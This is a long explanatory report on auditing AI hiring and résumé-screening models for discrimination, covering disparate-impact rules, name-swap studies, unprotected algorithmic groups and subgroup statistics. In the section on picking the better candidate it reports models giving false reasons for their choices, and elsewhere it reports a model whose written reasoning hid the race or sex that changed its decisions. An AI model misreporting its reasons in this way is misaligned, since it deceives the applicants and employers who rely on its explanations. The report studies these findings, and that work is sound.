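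Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has the largest gap. It advanced about 40.5% of the White-named candidates and 43.5% of the Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.93, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. A gap of about the same size, 3.2 points, failed the rule in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment because employers called back only about 6.5% of the Black-named applicants, which made the ratio roughly 0.67. Counting rejections also makes GPT-3.5-turbo look worse, since it rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones.

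Gao and colleagues also compared male and female names for 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two had no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, favoured women by 5.8 points and advanced only about a quarter of candidates, so men's impact ratio was about 0.79. This was the only one of the 27 comparisons by race or sex in which the ratio fell below 0.8.

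The significance test Gao and colleagues used, McNemar's test, considers only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo there were 1,396 such pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. If names made no systematic difference, the split would be close to even. With $b$ pairs favouring one group and $c$ favouring the other, the statistic is

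$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is about 186, and chance would push it above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, favouring the White-named candidate in about half of them. It advanced so few people that more than two-fifths of the White-named candidates it accepted had an otherwise identical counterpart whom it rejected. Particular names may have affected the answer, or the model may not always answer the same prompt the same way, even though the researchers set it to minimise randomness. Either way, many of its decisions were arbitrary, which a comparison of group averages would not show.

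Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first reversed it and then brought it closer to zero. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not test the explanation. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and the prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date without describing the work. Title VII protects everyone from racial discrimination, so favouring Black names is no more lawful than favouring White ones.

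### How the prompt changes the result

A simple prompt may also make a model look fairer than it would be in use. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested a language model on short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions, changing only the person's demographic details. Telling the model to ignore those details largely removed the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test and got a similar result with simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

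The gaps returned, even though the prompts still included warnings against bias. They reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, went from favouring Black candidates by 2 points to favouring them by 11. With a description of Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but they came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the mentions of diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

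Gaps this large could make a hiring screen fail the four-fifths rule. A screen that advanced 40% of one group and 52% of the other would have a ratio of 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold. The same employer might pass with a shorter prompt, so an auditor needs to test the exact prompt in use.

The wording of a job advert can also affect how a model scores candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair promised equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Adverts with such phrases lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's race, which real résumés seldom do, so the effect could be weaker in practice.

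Deleting names from résumés doesn't fully prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges over those of two mostly White universities of similar standing. An auditor could not find the bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

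Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the models internally. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. They averaged these lists for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

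Here $v$ is the original list of numbers, $u$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1, $v \cdot u$ is the candidate's position along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If the two groups' average positions are 1 and 3, every candidate ends up at 2. Together with the same change for sex, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. It lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer usually doesn't have when it rents a model from a developer.

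### Testing real applicants

Real applicants differ in more than their names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings, with names and other personal details removed. Candidates counted as selected if they scored at or above a model's median. For eight of the nine models, at least one racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8, and the lowest was 0.64. A name-swapping audit could not have found these disparities, because the models were not given names.

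The lowest ratio isn't always between the groups people expect. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American or Alaska Native candidates. The lowest ratio was 0.77, between Native American or Alaska Native candidates and Asian candidates, and its margin of error includes 0.8. GPT-4o selected Black candidates at 0.96 times the rate of White candidates, which is nearly equal.

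The comparison warrants caution because Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and were comparing the language models with the company's own product. Eightfold's product had a lowest racial ratio of 0.957 and was also more accurate. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it would score the successful one higher about 85% of the time, against 77% for the best language models. "Successful" meant reaching a stage such as an on-site interview or a job offer. If recruiters saw Eightfold's scores when deciding whom to advance, the comparison favoured its product. The data also combine many kinds of job, which can create or hide a gap, as the pymetrics figures showed.

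Removing signals of race and sex can leave a disparity even in much simpler models. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) used census data to test a method that rescores each person as if they belonged to the advantaged group and flags any decision that changes. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not close the gap, because education, working hours and type of employment were also correlated with the protected characteristics. Whether an employer may keep using such features depends on whether the job requires them, which rescoring cannot establish.

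### Can the model tell who is better qualified?

A screener can also appear fair because it barely assesses candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of the applicants in the audit by Gao and colleagues, which left little room for a gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms with résumés that didn't fit the job or were stuffed with keywords. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience, which Webster calls an "illusion of neutrality". The random hiring model that passes the four-fifths rule has the same problem, but an employer using one of these platforms may not realise that the software is close to guessing.

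Castleman and colleagues measured this ability more systematically. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then made better and worse versions by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones. They asked a model to pick the better candidate from a pair and let it decline to choose if it rated the two equal. The ranges below cover résumés written by two models.

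| Model | Correct choices, one qualification different | Correct choices, three different |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Llama-3.3-70B did no better on the harder pairs than the 50% expected from a coin toss, mostly because it picked neither candidate when one was clearly better. For most models, over 80% of errors were failures to pick a candidate, which are less harmful than picking the wrong one as long as a human then looks at both résumés. Accuracy was 9 points lower on average on real résumés posted on Reddit.

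When the two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose. For software-engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 18%. Models that picked someone sometimes gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. When the researchers forced a choice, models tended to pick White men least often, although the pattern varied by job and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Gao and colleagues also found bias in this direction in newer models.

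These scores would not validate a hiring test under the Uniform Guidelines, because they show only whether a model follows the job description, which may include requirements that the job doesn't need. A language model that applied Duke Power's diploma requirement without error would get a perfect score. Still, a model that can't follow the description is unlikely to predict who will do the job well, so this is an easy check to run first.

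### What developers measure

Developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. The bias tests in these cards have little to do with hiring. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes a paired test of ordinary conversations. A user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

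The test uses more than 600 prompts that often produced biased answers from an earlier model. Because OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as normal use, it divides the result by ten to estimate how often bias would occur in practice. A 2% difference on the test would therefore be reported as 0.2%. That may be a reasonable estimate across all conversations, but it could badly understate the bias for a company whose users mostly make difficult requests like these.

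OpenAI's bias test for GPT-5.6 compares only male and female names. The company's earlier study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reported on two genders, four racial and ethnic groups and 66 kinds of task. OpenAI acknowledged that not everyone shares their name with a chatbot, and that other information may also reveal a user's group.

A 2026 system card from Anthropic has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer. For example, the model might read a short text about a young man and an old man looking at a phone, then have to say which of them didn't know how to use it. If the answer isn't in the text, the model should say that it can't tell.

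Political even-handedness means treating requests from opposing political sides alike. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). A Claude model assigned the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check that used GPT-5 to grade 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that didn't do what the user had asked. An employer's selection rate doesn't depend on a grader's opinion in this way.

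None of these tests produces a selection rate, and an employer can learn almost nothing from a good result about how the model would treat its applicants. The tests are better suited to a chatbot that gives advice, where there are no selections to count and comparing replies may be the only test available.

### Testing the model or testing its use

The legal test fits best where an employer or lender uses the model, because an auditor can count actual decisions about applicants and a court can ask whether the job justifies the screen. The experiments by Karvonen and Marks strengthen this case by showing that a developer cannot certify a model as fair for every prompt its customers might write. Raman and colleagues also want companies that deploy these models to test them in context and keep testing after launch. An employer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may also take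 on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

But many employers have too few applicants for such a test to work. If an employer's screen had the same racial gap as Llama-3.1-8B, the employer would need roughly 2,000 applicants from each group for the gap to be significant in a z-test. A small company might never have that many, but a developer can test a model on 24,024 pairs before releasing it. The developer can also retrain the model or alter it internally, and one correction would reach every customer. Tests that each employer runs separately would also miss systemic rejection like that found in the pymetrics study.

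Developers could therefore run paired audits for common uses such as résumé screening, with a wide range of realistic prompts, and publish the results alongside a measure of whether the model can tell who is better qualified. Employers could use bad results to rule out a model or prompt. They should still check their own selection rates when the results are good, because a test that only swaps names would not detect the disparities that Anzenberg and colleagues found.

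Someone also has to connect the two kinds of evidence. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose which companies use their models and for what, so that researchers can trace a problem at one employer to the model and then to its other users. They would let regulators or certification bodies hold the commercially sensitive details. They think market pressure alone won't produce enough disclosure, and the small number of audits published under New York City's Local Law 144 supports this view.

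## What do these audits miss when the disadvantaged group has no legal protection?

The audits described so far compare legally protected groups, such as women or Black applicants. If a model harms people who share some other trait, these audits will detect the harm only to the extent that those people also belong to a protected group.

### A screen for career gaps

Suppose an employer's screen rejects everyone whose résumé has a gap of more than a year and passes everyone else. The employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 20% of the men have a gap that long. The result of an audit by sex depends on how many of the women have such a gap.

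| Women with a gap | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z | People rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0 | 400 |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 0.875 | 5.2 | 500 |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 9.8 | 600 |

In the first row, the screen rejects 400 people and the audit finds nothing. In the second, the screen passes the four-fifths rule, although with this many applicants a significance test would detect the difference between men's and women's pass rates. The screen fails the four-fifths rule once more than 36% of the women have a gap, as in the third row.

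The rule and its effect on any applicant with a gap are the same in all three rows. An auditor who compared people with and without gaps would find an impact ratio of zero every time, but neither Title VII nor the EU directives require that comparison.

Even an employer that fails the audit can fix the ratio without helping most of the people it rejected. Suppose that in the third row, 200 of the 400 women with gaps had left work to raise children, and none of the men had. If the employer adds an exception for childcare, it passes 80% of each sex and the ratio rises to 1.0, but it still rejects 200 men and 200 women whose gaps came from illness, caring for a parent or being unable to find work.

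Some applicants with employment gaps may have a claim of disability discrimination. The judge in the Workday case let the plaintiffs argue that such gaps act as a proxy for disability. But New York City's audits do not cover disability, and many employers have no record of which applicants are disabled, so an audit is unlikely to detect a disparity between disabled and other applicants.

### Language models that prefer their own writing

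The career-gap screen is invented, but experiments have found similar effects in current software. Many applicants now use a language model to polish their résumés, and many employers use one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the employer's model favours text it wrote itself.

The researchers started with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were in common use. They removed the opening summary from each, had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and changed nothing else. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one of which it had written. Bias was the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the other. When the other summary was written by a human, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. A bias of 82%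 means that a model chose its own summary 91 times in 100.

The models may prefer their own summaries because they write better ones. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and other features. They also had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. If a model picks its own summary in 95% of the pairs where people also preferred it, but picks the human's summary in only 30% of the pairs where people preferred that one, then better writing, at least as those judges saw it, can't explain the difference of 65 percentage points.

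In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. These figures correspond to impact ratios of 0.81 to 0.63, so many of these screens would fail the four-fifths rule if the law protected people who write their own résumés.

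The effect could well be smaller in practice, because the models compared only the summaries. A screener that reads the whole résumé can also use job titles, dates and qualifications, which would be the same in both versions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also no longer the newest.

Using a chatbot may not solve the applicant's problem, because their chances could depend on whether they picked the same product as the employer. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own summaries to those of other models, by 69% against a Llama model and 28% against GPT-4o, while those two models did not consistently prefer their own. Xu and colleagues removed between 17% and 63% of the bias against human writers by telling the model to ignore who had written the text, or by letting it vote alongside smaller models that are worse at recognising their own work.

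### Which of these traits are also proxies

Applicants have a better legal position if the trait that hurts them also correlates with a protected characteristic. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) collects examples of unexpected inputs that companies have used. Some lenders have considered whether people use capital letters on forms. Dutch insurers have charged more for flats whose number includes a letter, such as 4A. In one hiring dataset, applicants who used Chrome did better than those who used the browser that came with their computer. The table shows roughly which traits could support a claim.

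| Trait | Protected characteristics it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Career gap | Sex, disability |
| Writing in a dialect | Race or ethnic origin |
| Mistakes typical of a second language | National or ethnic origin |
| No capital letters on a form | Possibly national origin, since Arabic and Chinese have none |
| Résumé written without a language model | Possibly age, if older people use chatbots less |
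| Letter in a flat number | Probably none |

A model that marked down features of African American English, for example, would be using a fairly close proxy for race, and an audit by race might detect it. The employer would then have to show that the job requires standard written English, which is easier to show for an editing job than for a warehouse job. But a white applicant who writes informally because of poor schooling would have no disparate-impact claim, even if the model gave that applicant the same low score as one who writes in African American English. The experiment by Xu and colleagues did not measure whether self-preference hurts any protected group more than others.

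A company can also hide a proxy by mixing groups. Wachter points out that an audience such as "winter sport enthusiasts" can be varied enough to conceal how badly a decision affects, say, the women in it. The law protects some of the people harmed, but they will have trouble proving that they belong to a disadvantaged group.

### Sickness, obesity and electricity meters

People whose trait is neither protected nor a proxy for a protected trait have sometimes asked courts to extend the list of protected grounds. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, refused to do so in *Chacón Navas*, its first important case on the subject. A catering company in Spain had dismissed a woman after she had been off sick for about seven months. The Spanish court wanted to treat this as disability discrimination, because sickness can lead to a permanent disability and protection might then come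 too late. According to the European court's press release on the judgment, *The Court Rules for the First Time on the Concept of 'Disability'* (2006), a disability has to hinder someone's working life and be likely to last a long time. Sickness is different, and judges may not add it to the directive's list as a separate ground. An applicant with a career gap caused by an illness would therefore have to show that the illness amounted to a disability.

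The European Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to body weight in *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), usually known as *Kaltoft*. Karsten Kaltoft had worked as a childminder for a Danish town for about 15 years and had been obese throughout. In 2010 the town dismissed him, saying there were fewer children to look after. He was the only childminder to lose his job. Both sides agreed that his weight had come up at a meeting about the dismissal, but they disagreed about whether it had influenced the decision. The Court held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination. The directive's list of protected characteristics is exhaustive, so courts may not extend it by analogy.

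Obesity can still count as a disability if it comes with a long-term impairment that hinders someone's full participation in working life, according to the official headnote reproduced in *Case C-354/13, Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)*. The Court's definition includes people who can work but with difficulty, whereas the Danish government argued that Kaltoft was not disabled because nothing suggested he had been unable to do his job. But someone whose weight has no effect on their work gets no protection from an employer who dislikes fat people, even though weight is least relevant in that case.

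The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list of protected grounds, which includes property and social origin. But in *Kaltoft*, the Court said that the Charter did not apply because the dismissal fell outside the scope of EU law. Weerts and colleagues note that the directives do not cover income or socio-economic background either, although many people worry about algorithms that disadvantage poor people. The newer consumer credit rules refer to the Charter's list, but they help borrowers, not job applicants.

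A third case, the European Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), helps some people who lack the protected characteristic. The electricity company CHEZ put its meters in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, while customers elsewhere had them at 1.70 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, suspected that the company was overcharging her but could not read her meter to check.

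According to the Traveller Law Database's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v. Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia C-83/14*, Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court let her rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the company's practice of placing the meters high affected her too. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because the residents were Roma. The Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, an account from the claimant's side, adds that the Court considered the practice too stigmatising to justify even if safety had been the only motive. The company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave its final decision.

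*CHEZ* might help the men in the third version of the career-gap example. If the screen indirectly discriminates against women, a man it rejects for the same reason suffers alongside them, much as Nikolova did. The case concerned ethnic origin, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to sex. Cox (2015), one of Nikolova's lawyers, points out that someone who does not share the disadvantage cannot complain of it. The ruling would not help the men or the women in the first version, where the screen affects both sexes equally and they have no protected group to be associated with.

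US federal law also uses closed lists. Title VII covers five characteristics, other statutes add age and disability, and an employer may generally reject people for anything else. Legislators can add to these lists. Wachter cites the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops US employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them, and notes that Quebec protects "social condition", which includes poverty. But legislators must know about a trait and be able to describe it before they can add it, which is a serious problem if the trait is a pattern that only a model has detected.

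### Wachter's theory of artificial immutability

Wachter calls the people disadvantaged by such patterns "algorithmic groups." Some groups, like dog owners or video gamers, are easy to describe. Others make no sense to humans, because a model has defined them by mouse movements, pixels in a photograph or how often they use certain words. Unlike proxies, neither kind of group is related to a protected characteristic.

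She first concludes that existing theories of discrimination mostly can't cover these groups. Owning a dog is neither an inborn trait, like race, nor a fundamental choice, like religion. Many philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it treats people as inferior, but a model does not consider dog owners inferior. It is also hard to argue that the law should raise a group to everyone else's level if nobody can identify the group or whom to compare it with.

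Wachter's own argument starts from the purpose of anti-discrimination law. Most scholars think the law should give people a fair chance to get an education, a job, a loan or a home, and to plan their lives. People can plan only if they know what decision-makers look for and can do something about it. Wachter therefore wants the criteria to be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and to have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision.

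Decisions based on traits that people can't change are already suspect under anti-discrimination law. Wachter argues that AI creates new traits of this kind. These traits aren't biologically fixed, but in practice people have no control over them. She calls this "artificial immutability" and identifies five sources of it. The examples below are adapted from hers.

| Source | What it means | Example |
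|---|---|---|
| Opacity | People cannot find out how the model groups them | A lender secretly scores how fast applicants scroll through its website |
| Vagueness | The explanation is too general to act on | A bank says that Facebook friends matter, but not which friends or how much |
| Instability | The criteria change or behave unpredictably | A retrained hiring model penalises an answer that it used to reward |
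| Involuntariness and invisibility | Software records things people do not control or notice | A video interview tracks eye movements and heartbeat |
| Lack of a social concept | The group has no meaning outside the model | People whose photographs share a pattern of pixels |

If Wachter is right, telling people how a model works will often not be enough. An applicant who learns that software is tracking their eyes still can't do much about how their eyes move, and doesn't know what the ideal movement would be. Wachter therefore puts more weight on control than on transparency.

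The theory fits some of this section's examples much better than others. It fits self-preference well, because applicants do not know which language model the employer uses, and the employer may switch to another. An announced rule against career gaps fits poorly, because the rule is clear and stable and everyone knows what a career gap is. The gap is immutable only in the ordinary sense that a person can't go back and fill it. The theory therefore helps the most unusual groups more than it helps people with a familiar disadvantage that legislators happen to have left out.

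Wachter's theory is also very broad. Opacity and instability are properties of a model, so they affect everyone it assesses, and almost anyone it rejects could say that the reason was artificially immutable. Wachter accepts that using such a trait can be justified, just as airlines may require pilots to have good eyesight, and she leaves the justification to be judged case by case. That is reasonable for a theory of harm, but it means nearly all the difficult decisions would depend on a test of justification.

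### Objections to protecting these groups

Every useful model puts somebody at a disadvantage, since its purpose is to tell people apart. A model's mistakes can also define a group. If a model is right about 840 of 1,000 applicants, the other 160 form a group for which its accuracy is zero, and any imperfect model will have such a group. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) quotes this objection from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues, who used it to explain why no one can demand statistical fairness for every possible subgroup. The objection is decisive against a rule that models must treat all groups equally well, but weaker against a rule that lets models treat groups differently if there is a good reason, because an employer can have a good reason for using a screen that makes mistakes.

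Another objection is that anti-discrimination law exists to deal with a history of subordination, which dog owners don't have. Several of the scholars Wachter discusses hold some version of this view. Patrick Shin thinks the protected groups have little in common except a history of injustice. Iyiola Solanke proposes ten questions about stigma, such as whether a trait is used as a social label and whether it cuts people off from important resources. That approach might protect people with tattoos but would not protect people who share a pattern of pixels. Tarunabh Khaitan doesn't require a long history but does want the disadvantage to be substantial and lasting, and usually to affect more than one part of a person's life, whereas a model may put someone in a group for only one decision.

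Wachter concedes most of this but answers that losing a job or a loan does the same damage to a person's plans whatever the reason. That is true of the individual loss, but it leaves out part of what made Duke Power's rules so harmful. Black workers in North Carolina faced similar barriers in schools, housing and most other workplaces, so one more rejection harmed them more than it would have harmed somebody with good alternatives. The objection gives a good reason to treat race and sex as more urgent, but it doesn't show that other people need no protection, particularly if they face the same screen wherever they apply. The US ban on genetic discrimination shows that legislators do not always wait for a history of stigma before protecting people.

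The third, practical objection is that if the list of protected characteristics had no end, an employer could never know that it had tested for everything, and courts would have to hear claims from video gamers and users of a particular web browser. Open lists do exist, however. Bulgarian law forbids discrimination because of a person's "personal situation", and the national equality body relied on those words in Nikolova's case. It decided in 2012 that CHEZ had discriminated against her because of where her shop was, so it didn't have to determine anyone's ethnicity. The Sofia court that reviewed the decision thought the real issue was the Roma origin of most of the district's residents.

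That disagreement shows a benefit and a drawback of an open list. Nikolova got a ruling without proving a link to ethnicity, but the ruling treated a practice confined to Roma districts as a matter of location. Courts usually keep open lists manageable by accepting only traits comparable to those already listed. Wachter thinks algorithmic groups are unlikely to pass that test. An open list would then help people with familiar disadvantages, such as poverty, but do little for groups that only a model can identify. If courts dropped the test, the objection about endless claims would be much harder to answer.

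### When every employer uses the same screen

Creel and Hellman ask when an arbitrary rejection wrongs the person rejected, whoever that person is, so they don't have to decide which groups deserve protection. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they settle on calling a decision procedure arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. For example, a manager who interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces will probably miss good candidates, but Creel and Hellman argue that this does not wrong the applicants. An applicant who complains is in effect saying that the employer has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why the employer would owe that to the applicant.

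They think one employer's odd preferences are not a moral problem, since the applicant can go to another employer with different ones, but they allow two exceptions. An employer that advertises certain qualifications may owe it to applicants to use them, because people have spent time applying on that basis. Rejecting someone because of race is also wrong, even if it is efficient.

An employer's odd preference does more harm when every other employer shares it. Creel and Hellman imagine a training dataset in which the few people who attended Williams College happen to have been bad employees. A model learns to reject Williams graduates, and many companies buy it. Those graduates then lose access to a large part of the job market because of an accident in the data. Exclusion on that scale does serious harm and needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even an accurate rule may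 not be justified, because profit is a weak reason for shutting someone out of a whole field.

Breaking up a dominant vendor would help but might not be enough, because competing vendors often train on the same data. Creel and Hellman give the example of ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled pictures. Different models trained on it make similar mistakes, such as using a picture's background to identify the animal in it.

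One suggestion is to add randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model selects all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate model selects all except Alice. If ten employers use the first model, Juan gets ten rejections and Alice gets none. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each applicant, Juan and Alice can each expect about five rejections, and the chance that all ten employers reject Juan is 1 in 1,024. The employers make the same number of mistakes on average, but one person is unlikely to bear all of them.

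Choosing among models at random helps a person only if the models score that person differently. It might have done little at pymetrics, where different models scored the same stored game results. Likewise, if every accurate model penalises career gaps, randomising won't help anyone who has one. Employers would have to use different information as well as different models.

Of the two theories, Creel and Hellman's gives the clearer limit. It explains why a penalty for career gaps may be tolerable at one firm but not in a product used by hundreds, and it doesn't require proof that people with gaps resemble a protected group. Its weakness is that no single employer causes the exclusion. Each rejected the applicant only once, so the vendor is the more natural target for a legal duty. The theory also leaves people exposed to a good deal of unfairness from individual employers, which is a serious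 problem in a small town with only one or two.

### Remedies that need no protected group

Some existing rights apply to everyone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Creel and Hellman say such explanations can expose a forbidden reason, tell people what to improve, and let them correct a mistake, such as a bankruptcy that belongs to somebody else. The same right would help a job applicant whose résumé the software had misread as containing a gap. It would do less for someone with a real gap, who would learn why they keep being rejected but couldn't change the reason.

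Data-protection law has a similar strength and weakness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people see and correct the data a company holds about them, whatever group they belong to. But a career gap, a browser or a flat number may be recorded accurately, and the right to correct data doesn't help an applicant whose complaint is about the conclusion the company draws from it.

Wachter therefore supports a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a model for an important decision, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for a conclusion about someone, why that conclusion is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. The employer in the career-gap example would have to defend its rule even if the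 same share of men and women, 20%, had a gap.

The effect of such a duty would depend on how strong the evidence had to be. Wachter herself warns that AI can make almost anything look relevant, because it is built to find correlations. Suppose a large employer has records of 50,000 past employees, of whom 10,000 had a career gap. In the first year, 32% of those with a gap left, compared with 30% of the rest. With so many records, the difference is highly statistically significant (z ≈ 3.9). But if the employer rejected applicants for having a gap, at these rates 68 of every 100 people it rejected would have stayed. A duty to show only that a feature predicts something would allow this rule, so a useful duty would also have to cover how much the feature improves prediction and how many suitable people it excludes.

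The US could create such a duty by making employers prove business necessity for every screen, even if no protected group does worse. Nobody would then need to decide whether people with career gaps should be a protected group. But validating every screen would be expensive. A cheaper version, based on Creel and Hellman's argument, would cover only screens used across a large part of a job or credit market. Vendors of those screens could spread the cost over many clients, although they would still need evidence for each kind of job.

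## Can an auditor find disadvantaged groups that nobody named in advance?

An auditor who suspects that a model penalises career gaps can compare applicants with and without them. If nobody suspects a particular trait, the auditor has to compare many groups, and some will look disadvantaged just by chance.

### Why a search produces false alarms

Suppose an auditor has 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a career gap or applied by phone. Each fact defines two groups, for a total of 40. Combining the facts two at a time adds 760 groups, because there are 190 pairs and each has four possible combinations of answers. Combining them three at a time adds 9,120 more, from 1,140 sets of three with eight combinations each, which brings the total to 9,920.

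The auditor compares each group with everyone else, using a z-test at the 5% level. Even if the model has no real disparity, about 496 groups will show a statistically significant one. A critic could pick the worst of these and present it as a discovery.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A group then counts only if its z is beyond about 4.56 instead of 1.96, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search is at most 5%. The drawback is that the auditor needs more people. To detect a gap of size $d$ between two equal groups, each group needs roughly

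$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{cut-off}} + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

members, where $p$ is the selection rate and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a 10-point gap near a 50% selection rate, a single test needs about 390 people per group. With the correction, it needs about 1,460.

Few employers have that many applicants. The average position at pymetrics, the vendor that screened people with games, drew 2,404 applications. If half the applicants had each trait, a group defined by three unrelated traits would contain about 300 people, and an audit would probably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more. If one applicant in ten had each trait, the group would contain two or three people.

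The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it allows some false alarms but limits their share among the flagged groups. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real disparity, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for the smallest is 0.05/9,920, the threshold for the second is twice that, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. If the 200th p-value is the last to pass, its threshold is about 0.001, which corresponds to a z of 3.3 and about 850 people per group. The auditor would flag 200 groups and expect about 10 false alarms.

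This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or overlap in fairly harmless ways. A stricter version allows any overlap but would divide every threshold here by about 9.8. Bommasani and colleagues used the ordinary version for their corrected pymetrics figures.

An auditor can also search one part of the data for disadvantaged groups and test those groups on the rest. If the auditor tested only the ten groups that fared worst in the first half, each would need a z-score of about 2.8 in the second half. This only slightly reduces the total number of applicants needed, because each half needs its own, but the test remains valid even when an algorithm does the searching and nobody can count how many groups it considered.

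### Training a second model to find the worst-treated group

Testing groups one at a time soon becomes slow. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each person, an auditor can define over 1.3 million groups using up to three facts each. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) turned the search into a machine-learning problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

In their first example, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model accepts only the Black men and white women. Because it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, ordinary audits by race and by sex each give an impact ratio of 1.0, even though the model rejects every Black woman and every white man.

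Kearns and colleagues score the unfairness to a group $g$ by multiplying its size by its gap from the average:

$$\Pr(\text{in } g) \times \left|\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid g) - \Pr(\text{accepted})\right|$$

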